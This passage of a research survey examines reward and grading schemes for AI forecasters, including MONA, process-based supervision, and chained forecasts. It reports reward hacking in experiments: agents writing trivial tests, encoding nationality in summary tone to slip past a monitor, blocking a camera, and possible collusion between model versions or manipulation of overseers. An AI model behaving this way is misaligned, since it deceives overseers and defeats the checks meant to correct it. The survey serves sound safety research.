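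The model began to exploit the bias between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting. It tended to start sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, probably because training then reinforced both together. This matters for forecasting because some features that human raters overvalue do accompany accuracy. In the tournament, a factual style went with better forecasts, but raters gave it more weight than it deserved. A model trained on such ratings would probably adopt that style early, and its forecasts might also improve at first, so the gaming would initially look like progress.

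A trainer can detect the problem by comparing two scores during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap. A constant bias in the training judge can't widen the gap, because it raises every version's score by the same amount. In forecasting, the Brier score on recently resolved questions could replace the stronger judge. This is an advantage over medicine and essay writing, which have no equally objective measure, but it works only for questions that resolve during training.

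Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires neither a second judge nor an outcome. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing it. This likelihood rose as long as the model was really improving. With the weak judge, it levelled off or fell at about the time real progress stopped.

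Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at every step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither addresses whether its criteria correlate with accurate forecasts.

### Grading without an answer key

AI judges do well in many tests because they are given the right answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap models grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions. With the official answer, their reliability was 0.888, where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. When both were removed, reliability fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

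A forecast about Calder Air has no official answer on 1 March, so a judge has to grade it without the part of the rubric that mattered most in the exams. The judge can still use detailed criteria, but Lin didn't test detailed criteria without an official answer.

One response is to train the judge for its task. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two sources of reasoning rewards for a model that plans solutions for another model to carry out. Average accuracy was 51.54% with rewards from a general-purpose judge and 54.89% with rewards from a model trained to distinguish sound reasoning from subtly damaged versions. The paper suggests that the general-purpose judge gave too much credit to fluent reasoning that missed a constraint. A forecasting judge could be trained in a similar way on resolved questions, though luck in the outcomes would make the training signal much noisier.

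Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they can share the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human graders on seven sets of texts, including essays and chatbot replies. On criteria with several levels, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the humans. Some of this may come from unwritten conventions among the human graders, but the AI judges also made the same errors. When Jev, a fast model built for this kind of decision, was confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. If most judges mistake a well-told story about the airline for strong evidence, a panel of them will only seem to confirm the story.

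### Rewarding the reasons and the result together

If a grader can be fooled and an outcome can be lucky, a trainer might demand both good reasons and a good result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested this on reward models, which compare two answers and predict which one people prefer. The model lists its reasons before it chooses. Its outcome reward is 1 if the choice matches the human one and 0 if it does not. Its rationale reward depends on how well its reasons match those that human experts wrote down. The combined reward is the product:

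R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

A model therefore earns nothing for good reasons with the wrong choice, or for the right choice with none of the right reasons.

When the researchers rewarded only the rationale, the model learned to give good reasons and then make choices that contradicted them. They mention this in a brief note without figures, so the evidence is weak, but the cause is clear enough. The reward did not depend on the choice, so the model was not penalized for contradicting its reasons. A forecasting rubric that graded only the research would likewise not penalize a probability that contradicted it. DeepForecaster's rubric guards against this by also checking that the probability follows from the evidence.

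Rewarding the outcome alone made the reasoning worse. The model's agreement with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the outcome reward, and fell to almost zero with the combined one. The combined reward also improved the model's choices, with average accuracy on two benchmarks of 82.9% for the smaller model and 84.6% for the larger, compared with 76.8% and 80.3% for outcome-only training. Xu and colleagues describe a related danger in forecasting, where rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies that outcome.

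The "outcome" in this experiment was a human preference that the researchers already had on file. Multiplying a forecast's outcome reward by a grade would remove neither its delay nor its noise. The formula also needs care, because multiplying a negative Brier score by a higher grade would increase the penalty. Using one minus the Brier score avoids this. The four invented answers about Calder Air from the first section would then earn:

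| Basis of the rationale | Probability | Grade | Reward if the airline flies | Reward if it is grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One press report of a rescue loan | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.396 | 0.076 |
| Cash, debts and the record of similar airlines | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.408 |
| The same factors, with more doubt about the summer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.588 | 0.448 |
| A rumour of insolvency, taken as fact | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.455 |

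If the airline is grounded, the forecast based on the rumour still gets the higher reward, but only by 0.007, compared with 0.27 without the grade. Multiplying by the grade therefore removes most of the lucky guess's advantage. As when the grade is added, a model still does best by reporting the probability it believes, as long as the grade doesn't depend on that probability. But the model can again benefit from gaming the grader, because raising its grade by 10% raises its reward by 10%, whatever happens to the airline.

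### When people had to answer for their reasoning

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the same options in a randomized experiment on human forecasters. More than a thousand people took part during the last season of the same intelligence tournament. The season lasted ten months and had 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be accountable for process, accuracy, both or neither. Process meant how well participants followed the tournament's guidelines for good forecasting. Those in the accuracy condition received the same guidelines but weren't evaluated on whether they followed them.

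Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes. They expected accuracy to be the better target in the long run, because it leaves people free to try new methods and keep the ones that work.

People who were held accountable made better forecasts than those who weren't. Accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more than accountability for process, and the gap widened over the ten months. Accountability for both also improved forecasts more than accountability for process alone. But forecasters accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those accountable for both did this better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

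The human ratings that correlated at only 0.07 with accuracy came from the same season and used the same guidelines. This suggests that process accountability had weaker results because visibly following the guidelines was a poor proxy for accuracy. Chang and colleagues also warn that such comparisons depend on how each condition is designed. Better guidelines or faster feedback might have made process accountability more effective.

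The experiment is the closest human parallel to choosing between outcome and reasoning rewards, but it probably understates the risk of gaming. Its participants knew that someone would evaluate their reasoning and could decide how much to care, whereas training directly reinforces whatever earned a good grade. The experiment also didn't involve long waits for outcomes. The season lasted only ten months, many questions resolved during it, and participants could learn from the news while they waited.

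Accountability does not always improve judgment, even in people. In the studies in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania doctoral dissertation, it generally did not improve judgments on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance, and it sometimes made them worse.

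## Short-sighted training with far-sighted grading

Graders can be fooled, so a trainer who can get outcomes needs a good reason to reward reasoning instead. The usual reason is safety. If a model's reward depends only on a judgment made before the outcome occurs, training never reinforces the model for influencing that outcome.

### Trusting the method instead of the result

Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued in 2022 that people can trust a system because it has worked before, or because they understand what each part does and why it should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

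Ought gives two arguments for training AI on the process rather than on outcomes. The first is that many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of vaccines over years or decades, have no usable outcome data. Data about the next 30 minutes are far easier to collect than data about the next 30 years, so training on outcomes alone would favor skills like short-term persuasion over long-range planning. The second is that a capable enough system will eventually game whatever measures its outcomes, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

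Replayed questions weaken the first argument for horizons of up to a year or so, but they are no help with a 30-year forecast.

Ought also describes a compromise, with the example of an AI that advises a business. Outcome-based training would reward the decisions that raised returns. Process-based training would have the AI imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with good analytical tools. In the compromise, people narrow the options using their judgment, and an opaque predictor of long-term results only chooses between actions that look about equally good.

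The main weakness, which Ought admits, is that training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure. The parts then no longer have separate meanings that people can check. Researchers in computer vision and language processing started with structured systems and later abandoned them for systems trained as a whole.

### Auditing a step before anyone takes it

Ought wants people to understand the parts of a system. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defends a version without this requirement. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). Byrnes had objected that each visible step is itself the outcome of hidden thinking, so that calling such a system process-based was almost a "shell game". It took a 7,000-word comment thread to establish that Karnofsky's version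 allows the thinking to stay hidden. It works like this:

1. The AI thinks in isolation, without live internet access or anyone to talk to.
2. It proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email.
3. Occasionally, an auditor judges the proposal before anyone carries it out.
4. The trainer uses the auditor's mark to update only what the AI did since its previous step.

If there is no audit, the step is simply executed and has no effect on training, as Karnofsky specifies in the comment thread.

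Suppose the agent that manages the loan to Calder Air drafts an email that would frighten another creditor, bankrupt the airline and make the agent's own forecast come true. An outcome reward would reinforce writing such emails if the plan worked. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the auditor sees only the draft, and nothing that happens after someone sends it can affect the update.

Byrnes agrees that this solves a specific problem, where an AI might happen to gain a little influence and score better as a result, and training then reinforces the habit until nobody can control the AI. Under this scheme, an AI that has acquired long-term goals in some other way could still act on them without warning.

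The scheme also trains the AI to propose steps that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations to turn gradually into subtle manipulation, and even disinformation where the auditor can't check the facts. Karnofsky replies that overselling a proposal isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI takeover, and Byrnes tends to agree.

Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree about how much danger remains. Karnofsky thinks an AI is noticeably less likely to cause harm by learning the wrong goals than by being rewarded for unintended results. Byrnes still considers wrong goals a massive problem, because long hidden brainstorming would train an AI to plan, invent strategies and anticipate its auditor. He also expects the scheme to make the AI much less capable, perhaps so much that it could do nothing significant. But he is thinking of future systems that learn somewhat like human brains,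 and he says his view may not apply to language models.

### How MONA changes the update

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the same idea into an algorithm and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximizes

rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ],

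where rₜ is the immediate reward and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. Under MONA, it learns to maximize

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can think years ahead but must not look at what the action actually led to. In the update for the loan agent, the December reward R multiplied the direction for every action since March. MONA multiplies each action's direction by that action's own rₜ + Aₜ.

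Suppose the loan agent can start by asking Calder Air for its accounts, or by getting permission to edit the flight-tracking page that will later determine its reward. The overseer scores asking for the accounts 0.5 and getting the permission only 0.2, because it can't see what the permission is for. The accounts lead to a further reward of 0.6 by December, and the permission leads to a further 1. With no discount, ordinary training adds these later rewards to the overseer's scores, for totals of 1.1 and 1.2, and so reinforces getting the permission. MONA uses only the overseer's scores, so it reinforces asking for the accounts. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the plan to tamper with the page, as long as it scores the plan's first step below the alternative.

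Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect, through that thing, a reward it is trained to maximize. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for that action, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. One of the MONA agent's two rewards is the overseer's approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer.

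The MONA paper also proves that short-sighted training needn't make an agent less capable. If the approval always equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If it equals the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who could grade a forecaster this well would already know nearly everything the trainer hoped to teach it.

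### Three experiments

In all three experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge marked the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

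The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

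The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality deducted less than 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for English applicants, whose nationality meant rejection, than for Welsh applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

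The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earned 1 point, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon step by step, the agent blocked the camera more often. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

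On the loan task, MONA gave up more than half of the measured reward, but only the part that came from using nationality. On a task with a flawless reward, giving up reward would mean performing worse. For example, move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have taught that move, because no human overseer would have predicted its value.

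David Lindner, one of the researchers, was more hopeful in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan. Filan pointed out that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it, and Lindner thought that a panel of experts might have learned to approve such moves. He argued that judging a research proposal is much easier than coming up with one, so an agent could become better than its overseer.

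In forecasting, a model trained this way would miss any pattern that no grader knows about. If lenders to regional airlines nearly always back down in the final week, an outcome reward could teach a model this even if nobody had noticed. A reasoning reward would penalize the model for assuming it without evidence. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most of the cheating.

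### When the whole task is one answer

MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned a stored answer. The researchers discouraged this with a separate penalty on long programs.

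Lindner argues that cheating in one step is easier to catch, because the agent has fewer ways to cheat and can't first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. Filan asked why MONA's agent didn't write trivial tests, since they should have earned full marks if they were correct. Lindner replied that the AI judge probably scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions covered only correctness, and that the team hadn't run the experiment with a judge that ignored thoroughness. The result may therefore depend partly on a fortunate bias in the judge. Without that bias, MONA would push the agent neither towards trivial tests nor away from them.

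A forecaster that gives one answer to each question has no later steps, so the sum in the ordinary objective has only its first term, and ordinary training and MONA make the same update. MONA then adds only the rule that the overseer must not see the outcome, which a reasoning reward already follows. Under that rule, the model can still write a rationale that merely pleases the grader, a failure that experiments with AI judges have shown repeatedly.

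MONA could be more useful for a forecaster that works in stages, such as DeepForecaster, which summarizes its research after each segment. Leaving conflicting evidence out of a summary makes the next segment easier to write and to grade, much as trivial tests made programming easier. Training that adds up the marks for all segments can therefore reward the omission. When each mark reinforces only its own segment, training rewards the omission only if the judge fails to penalize it when grading that segment.

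### Approval that depends on results

The overseer's estimate has to come from somewhere, and the most accurate methods use the most information about results. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the estimate.
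4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality, and the result sets the approval.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The three experiments used the second method. To test a method close to the fourth, the researchers passed each loan summary to a separate model that they didn't train, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because it had learned to influence the other model's decision instead of its own later one.

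Prediction markets are a borderline case. The *MONA* team's blog post, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, lists them as a legitimate source of approval because they don't reveal what actually happened. But the full paper warns that traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without pointing out the trick. Similarly, if a market estimated how well a published forecast about Calder Air would score, traders who expected an alarming forecast to scare the lenders could bid up its price. The model would then be rewarded for the forecast's expected influence before any lender had reacted to it.

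Even an overseer who only imagines the future can make this mistake. Filan describes an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves the first paragraph, without realizing that the book will sell because it contains effective propaganda. Lindner accepts that the best strategy under MONA could include such a plan, but thinks training is unlikely to find it.

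Filan concludes that the danger comes from overseers with intermediate foresight. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the first step, and one who sees the whole plan will reject it. The plan succeeds only if the overseer foresees the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. A forecasting judge could easily be in this position, because it might have learned from experience that alarming forecasts about weak companies tend to come true, but not why they do.

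Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, set out to test how the choice of approval affects safety in the grid with the camera. He first confirmed the original contrast from data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training. He then replaced the perfect approval with two small models trained on recorded games. One predicted the chance of intended behavior and the other the chance of cheating, and the difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

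| Training on the grid | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. Heath also didn't test the fourth and fifth methods, which depend most on results. The best evidence about those is still the experiment in which the agent learned to steer a second model.

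A forecasting judge trained on resolved questions would work like Heath's learned approval, because a forecast's outcome could never affect its own grade. If the old forecasts had been public, the judge might still learn to give higher grades to the kind that influences events. Training it on forecasts that nobody had read would avoid this.

### Two ways to earn a better mark

The effect of showing outcomes to a grader can be stated exactly. Let m(y, o) be the mark for answer y when the outcome is o, and let P(o | y) be the probability of that outcome after the answer. If the model switches from y to a different answer y′, its expected mark changes by

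Σ P(o | y) · [m(y′, o) − m(y, o)] + Σ [P(o | y′) − P(o | y)] · m(y′, o),

with both sums over the possible outcomes. The first sum is what the model gains by getting a better mark for the same outcomes. The second is what it gains by changing the outcomes.

In the earlier example, lenders react to the forecast, and the mark is the negative Brier score. Changing the forecast from 0.5, the accurate answer, to 1 lowers the first sum by 0.25, because the new forecast is less accurate for the same outcomes. It also raises the airline's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 0.30 through the second sum, so the model gains 0.05 overall by giving a worse forecast.

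On a replayed question, the answer can't change the outcome, so the second sum is zero and only accuracy counts. The second sum is also zero for a reasoning reward, because the grade doesn't depend on the outcome, but the first sum then measures only how highly the grader rates the reasoning. On a live question with a published forecast, both sums count unless the trainer compares several answers scored against the same outcome, as GRPO does.

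Outcome information makes the grader harder to fool. It restores the forecaster's incentive to influence results only if the forecast can change an outcome that the grader observes or predicts. A grader who has to predict outcomes can avoid this problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

| Training signal | Optimization horizon | Gameability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on replayed questions | Minutes | Low, if the answer doesn't leak into the question or the search results | Seconds |
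| Outcome reward on live questions | Up to the resolution date if the forecast can affect the event, otherwise minutes | Low if nobody reads the forecast and the model can't act, higher if it can affect the event or the record | Days to years |
| Reasoning reward | Minutes, if the grader uses no later results | High, because the model can learn to please the grader | Minutes |

The safety argument for grading reasoning is strongest for agents that act over many steps and for published forecasts on live questions. It gives little reason to avoid outcome rewards on replayed questions, because those rewards keep training just as short-sighted and are harder to game. None of these signals can establish with certainty how far ahead the trained model's goals extend.

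Replay can't supply outcomes for the decades-long forecasts that Ought had in mind, so a trainer has to rely on a grader's judgment or find a nearer target, such as the forecast the model itself will make a month later.

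## Replacing a distant outcome with nearer targets

In a 2026 Redwood Research post on recursive forecasting, Arun imagines a company asking its AI model, Requiem, in August 2032 who will win the presidential election in November. Requiem's forecasts for the next week or two have been excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. Its answer about the election is more polished than any of these shorter-range forecasts. But by October, events have diverged from its reasoning, even on intermediate questions that Requiem normally gets right. Arun attributes this to its training. The company always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered, scoring one-month forecasts against what happened and having a reward model grade longer-range ones immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately, but on longer-range questions it learned to give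 answers that impressed the reward model.

Requiem could have forecast the election well, but its training did not reward it for doing so. Arun proposes fixing this by replacing the distant outcome with a series of targets, each a month away.

### A model that wants its reward soon

The remedy assumes a myopic reward-seeker, a model that picks whatever answer it expects to earn the most reward and cares only about reward that arrives soon, say within a month. "Myopic" here describes how far ahead the model's goals reach, not how it was trained. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker, a category that in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also includes models that want developers to keep using them. In Redwood Research's usage, such a motive is only a tendency to favor actions that the model expects to lead to a certain result, and it needn't involve a long-term plan.

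Delaying a reward doesn't change the direction of a training update, but it matters to this model, which aims at reward only within a limited horizon. If the model answers on 1 March and the reward comes on 1 December, the reward is beyond that horizon and gives it no reason to try. Nearer targets could remedy this, but they would not help with a model that had simply learned to flatter its readers, because such a model isn't aiming at reward.

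### Forecasting the next forecast

On 1 March, the trainer asks the model what it will forecast about Calder Air on 1 April. On 1 April, the trainer asks about the 1 May forecast and uses the new answer to score the old one. This continues until 1 November, when the model forecasts the event itself, and the trainer scores that last answer on 1 December. Every reward arrives within a month. A chain might look like this:

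| Date | Forecast | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.70 | April forecast, 0.65 | 0.0025 |
| 1 April | 0.65 | May forecast, 0.55 | 0.0100 |
| 1 May | 0.55 | June forecast, 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 1 June | 0.50 | July forecast, 0.60 | 0.0100 |
| 1 July | 0.60 | August forecast, 0.80 | 0.0400 |
| 1 August | 0.80 | September forecast, 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| 1 September | 0.90 | October forecast, 0.92 | 0.0004 |
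| 1 October | 0.92 | November forecast, 0.95 | 0.0009 |
| 1 November | 0.95 | Airline is flying, 1 | 0.0025 |

The nine changes add up to 0.30, the distance from the March forecast to the outcome.

The method resembles temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its estimate of a situation by comparing it with its own later estimate. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

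Here V(s) is the March forecast and V(s′) is the April forecast. The immediate reward r is 0, because nothing has resolved yet, and the discount γ is 1. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the March forecast moves from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.70) = 0.695. In the last step, the outcome replaces V(s′).

Temporal-difference learning teaches a program to make better estimates. Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to use what it already knows, so the scheme might work before any training, as soon as someone explains it to the model.

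### Why honest forecasts should score best

The argument runs backwards from the event. In November, the trainer scores the forecast against the outcome, so the model does best by stating its true probability. In October, the model can expect an honest November forecast, and the best prediction of that is its average value. The same holds for every earlier month. Under the Brier score, the best answer is therefore always the expected next forecast, and for honest forecasts

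E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the event given the information Iₜ available in month t. Suppose the lender will decide about the loan during March. There is an 80% chance that it extends the loan, which would put the airline's chance of survival at 0.8, and a 20% chance that it refuses, which would put it at 0.3. The expected April forecast is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as an honest March forecast of the event itself.

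Scoring the final forecast against the event is essential, because otherwise the model could answer 0.5 every month and have no measured error. The argument also assumes that later versions of the model are as good at detecting mistakes as earlier ones. If the March version can predict that the April version will overrate a rumour, and the April version doesn't detect the error, the March version scores better by matching the mistaken forecast than by correcting it.

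A nearer target is also less noisy. In the loan example, the April forecast has a variance of 0.04 around 0.7, while the outcome has a variance of 0.21. Separating a forecaster who says 0.7 from one who says 0.6 took about 340 outcomes, but would take only 64 April forecasts, provided those are right on average. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues instead score every dated forecast against the final outcome, which keeps errors in later forecasts out of the target but leaves all the noise in. Trainers can also blend the two targets, as is common in temporal-difference learning.

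### How a shared bias grows along the chain

Suppose the model likes optimistic answers a little for their own sake, and each version knows that the later ones do too. If m is the forecast it expects next month, it picks the p that maximizes

−(p − m)² + bp,

where b is the strength of the bias. The best answer is m + b/2. With b = 0.04, each version adds 0.02 to what it expects from the next. Over nine forecasts this adds up to 0.18, and the March forecast rises from 0.70 to 0.88. A direct forecast of the event would have been off by only 0.02.

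Arun points out that the bias grows exponentially under the logarithmic score, because each step multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor. Other errors enter only once. If the model lacks the skill to judge airlines, for example, its final forecast will be poor, but the chain does not multiply that error.

Arun seems too optimistic in expecting training to correct a growing bias quickly because the trainer can see the error each biased step produces. That error is only 0.02 per step, while news might move an honest forecast by about 0.15 in a typical month. It would take about 225 questions for the bias at any one step to stand out from that noise by two standard errors. Comparing the March forecasts directly with the outcomes would reveal the full 0.18 bias with about 26 questions, but it would require the nine-month wait that the chain was meant to avoid.

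Corrections also reach the longer-range forecasts in stages. Outcomes correct the one-month forecasts, which then correct the two-month forecasts, and so on. If the model learned each horizon separately, a mistake about the last month before resolution would take nine rounds to disappear from its nine-month forecasts. A model that applied the correction to all horizons at once would need fewer rounds.

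### Conditions for the chain to work

The final measurement must be sound, because if someone tampers with the record that settles the Calder Air question, the error will affect every forecast in the chain. For risks such as AI systems seizing control of their own rewards, Arun suggests forecasting early warning signs instead, such as failures in the systems that keep AI under control.

The forecasts must also have little influence on the event, as with any live scoring of published forecasts. Otherwise, the forecaster has an incentive to publish forecasts that change the outcome, and the chain shortens the reward delay without removing that incentive. If an optimistic March forecast calms the lenders within days, the April forecast will rise to reflect the better prospects for December, and the March forecast can score better because of its own influence.

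Versions of the model could also cooperate. Suppose news in July raises the honest forecast from 0.60 to 0.80, where it stays. The July forecast then loses 0.04 and the August forecast loses nothing. If the August version reports 0.70 instead, the two forecasts each lose 0.01. This halves the total penalty but makes the August forecast wrong. A version that maximizes only its own reward wouldn't do this, but one that maximizes reward across all versions might. Arun mentions this kind of collusion as a possible problem but is unsure how serious it is.

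Finally, the model has to believe that the trainer will keep its promises. If it suspects that it is in a test where nobody will compute the later rewards, it has reason to return to writing impressive prose. The arrangement would work almost as well if the model believed that the trainer scores only some of the chains. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AI models, which would also help with other agreements.

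The post argues for the scheme but reports no experiment. A simple first test would be to compare a model's answers to direct questions with its answers to chained ones.

### Two objections from readers

One reader objected that short-sighted AI is valuable because it doesn't plan far ahead, and that this method builds a far-sighted system out of short-sighted parts. A strong short-sighted model might therefore be more dangerous than it looks. The objection is correct about the system as a whole, since its March answer predicts what will happen in December. But the answer is only a probability, and nothing in the chain chooses actions to bring an outcome about. The risk returns when someone uses the forecasts to choose actions or to train another model. Arun warns against the latter. If developers rewarded a model whenever the forecaster predicted that it would pass a future safety audit,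 the model could learn to tamper with the audit.

Trainers could also use replayed questions, which are about past events that the model hasn't seen. A model trained on text collected around 2022, for example, could be tested on several years of later events. This would work for teaching skill, and because a replayed nine-month question can be scored at once, even a model that favors early rewards has reason to answer it well. But replay can't guarantee that the model will try equally hard on live questions. If a reward-seeking model recognizes that a nine-month question is live, it can infer that its answer won't be scored against the outcome for months.

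### Later market prices

A trainer who doesn't trust the model's own later forecasts can use someone else's. In the loan example, a prediction market on Calder Air would trade at about 0.8 or 0.3 in April, depending on what the lender had decided. The trainer could score the March forecast against that price.

Lee and colleagues analyze this choice with a simple model in which one event, like the lender's decision, happens between the question date and the outcome. In their simulations, the later price was sometimes a better target than either the outcome or the price on the question date. Traders in March may misjudge how likely the lender is to extend the loan, but by April they know its decision. The later price helps most when the event is hard to predict and the trainer has a moderate number of similar cases.

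Lee and colleagues also describe ways to combine prices with outcomes. In one earlier system, any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome counted as correct. If the market stood at 60% and the event happened, the model could answer anything from 60% to 75%. Where no market exists, they suggest using a single later forecast from the model itself as the target. This could cover questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching, but those forecasts would not be tied to an outcome.

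The training results so far concern current prices rather than later ones. In Levy's runs on Polymarket prices, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all ended about equally close to the market price. Levy's explanation is that the short news summaries given to all the models limited how well any of them could do.

Xu and colleagues say market rewards reduce variance but add bias, since prices also reflect thin trading, herd behavior and traders' mistakes. Someone could also distort a price on purpose, knowing it will end up in a model's training data.

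### Learning from a question while it is still open

News can reveal a mistake in a forecaster's research long before the outcome is known. If a journalist reports in April that Calder Air's loan falls due in June, and the accounts published in February already gave that date, the forecaster missed a date it could have found in its March research. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Milkyway that is built around such discoveries.

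Milkyway forecasts the same question several times before the question resolves. Each time, the model writes a note with its forecast, reasons, sources and remaining doubts. An editing program compares the notes and looks for factors the model failed to track, evidence it should have checked, and unjustified confidence. The program then makes a few small changes to a list of rules that the model reads the next time it returns to the question, while the model's parameters stay the same. The rules describe how to research the question and may not contain an answer or a specific fact.

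Milkyway scored 60.85 and 69.05 on two live tests, FutureX and FutureWorld, while the best competitor scored 57.55 and 66.27. A better-controlled experiment gave three versions the same model, questions and search budget, and measured how much each version's score rose between four days and one day before resolution.

| Model and date | Questions | Nothing carried over | Free-form notes | Milkyway's rules |
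|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | +3.7 | Not tested | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | +4.5 | Not tested | +15.5 |

The advantage is large and appears with all three models, but the samples are small and three of the rows probably share the same 28 questions.

The example that Wei and colleagues examine in detail is weaker evidence for the edited rules than it looks. Milkyway had to forecast a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei. It first used the wrong statistic and answered 35.20. It then answered 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, close to the correct 4.48, while the other versions ended near 27. But the big correction came three days before resolution, and the researchers state that no edited rule could affect a forecast until two days before. The rules therefore could not have caused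 the correction, though they may have kept the model using the right statistic afterward.

Milkyway also does little to solve the long-range problem. It improves later forecasts on a question but not the first one, and the experiment covered only a few days. Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the rules help with other questions. A trainer could turn the editor's findings into a reward for the March research, but the reward would again be a grader's opinion, though one based on more information than the grader had in March.

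### Predicting other good forecasters

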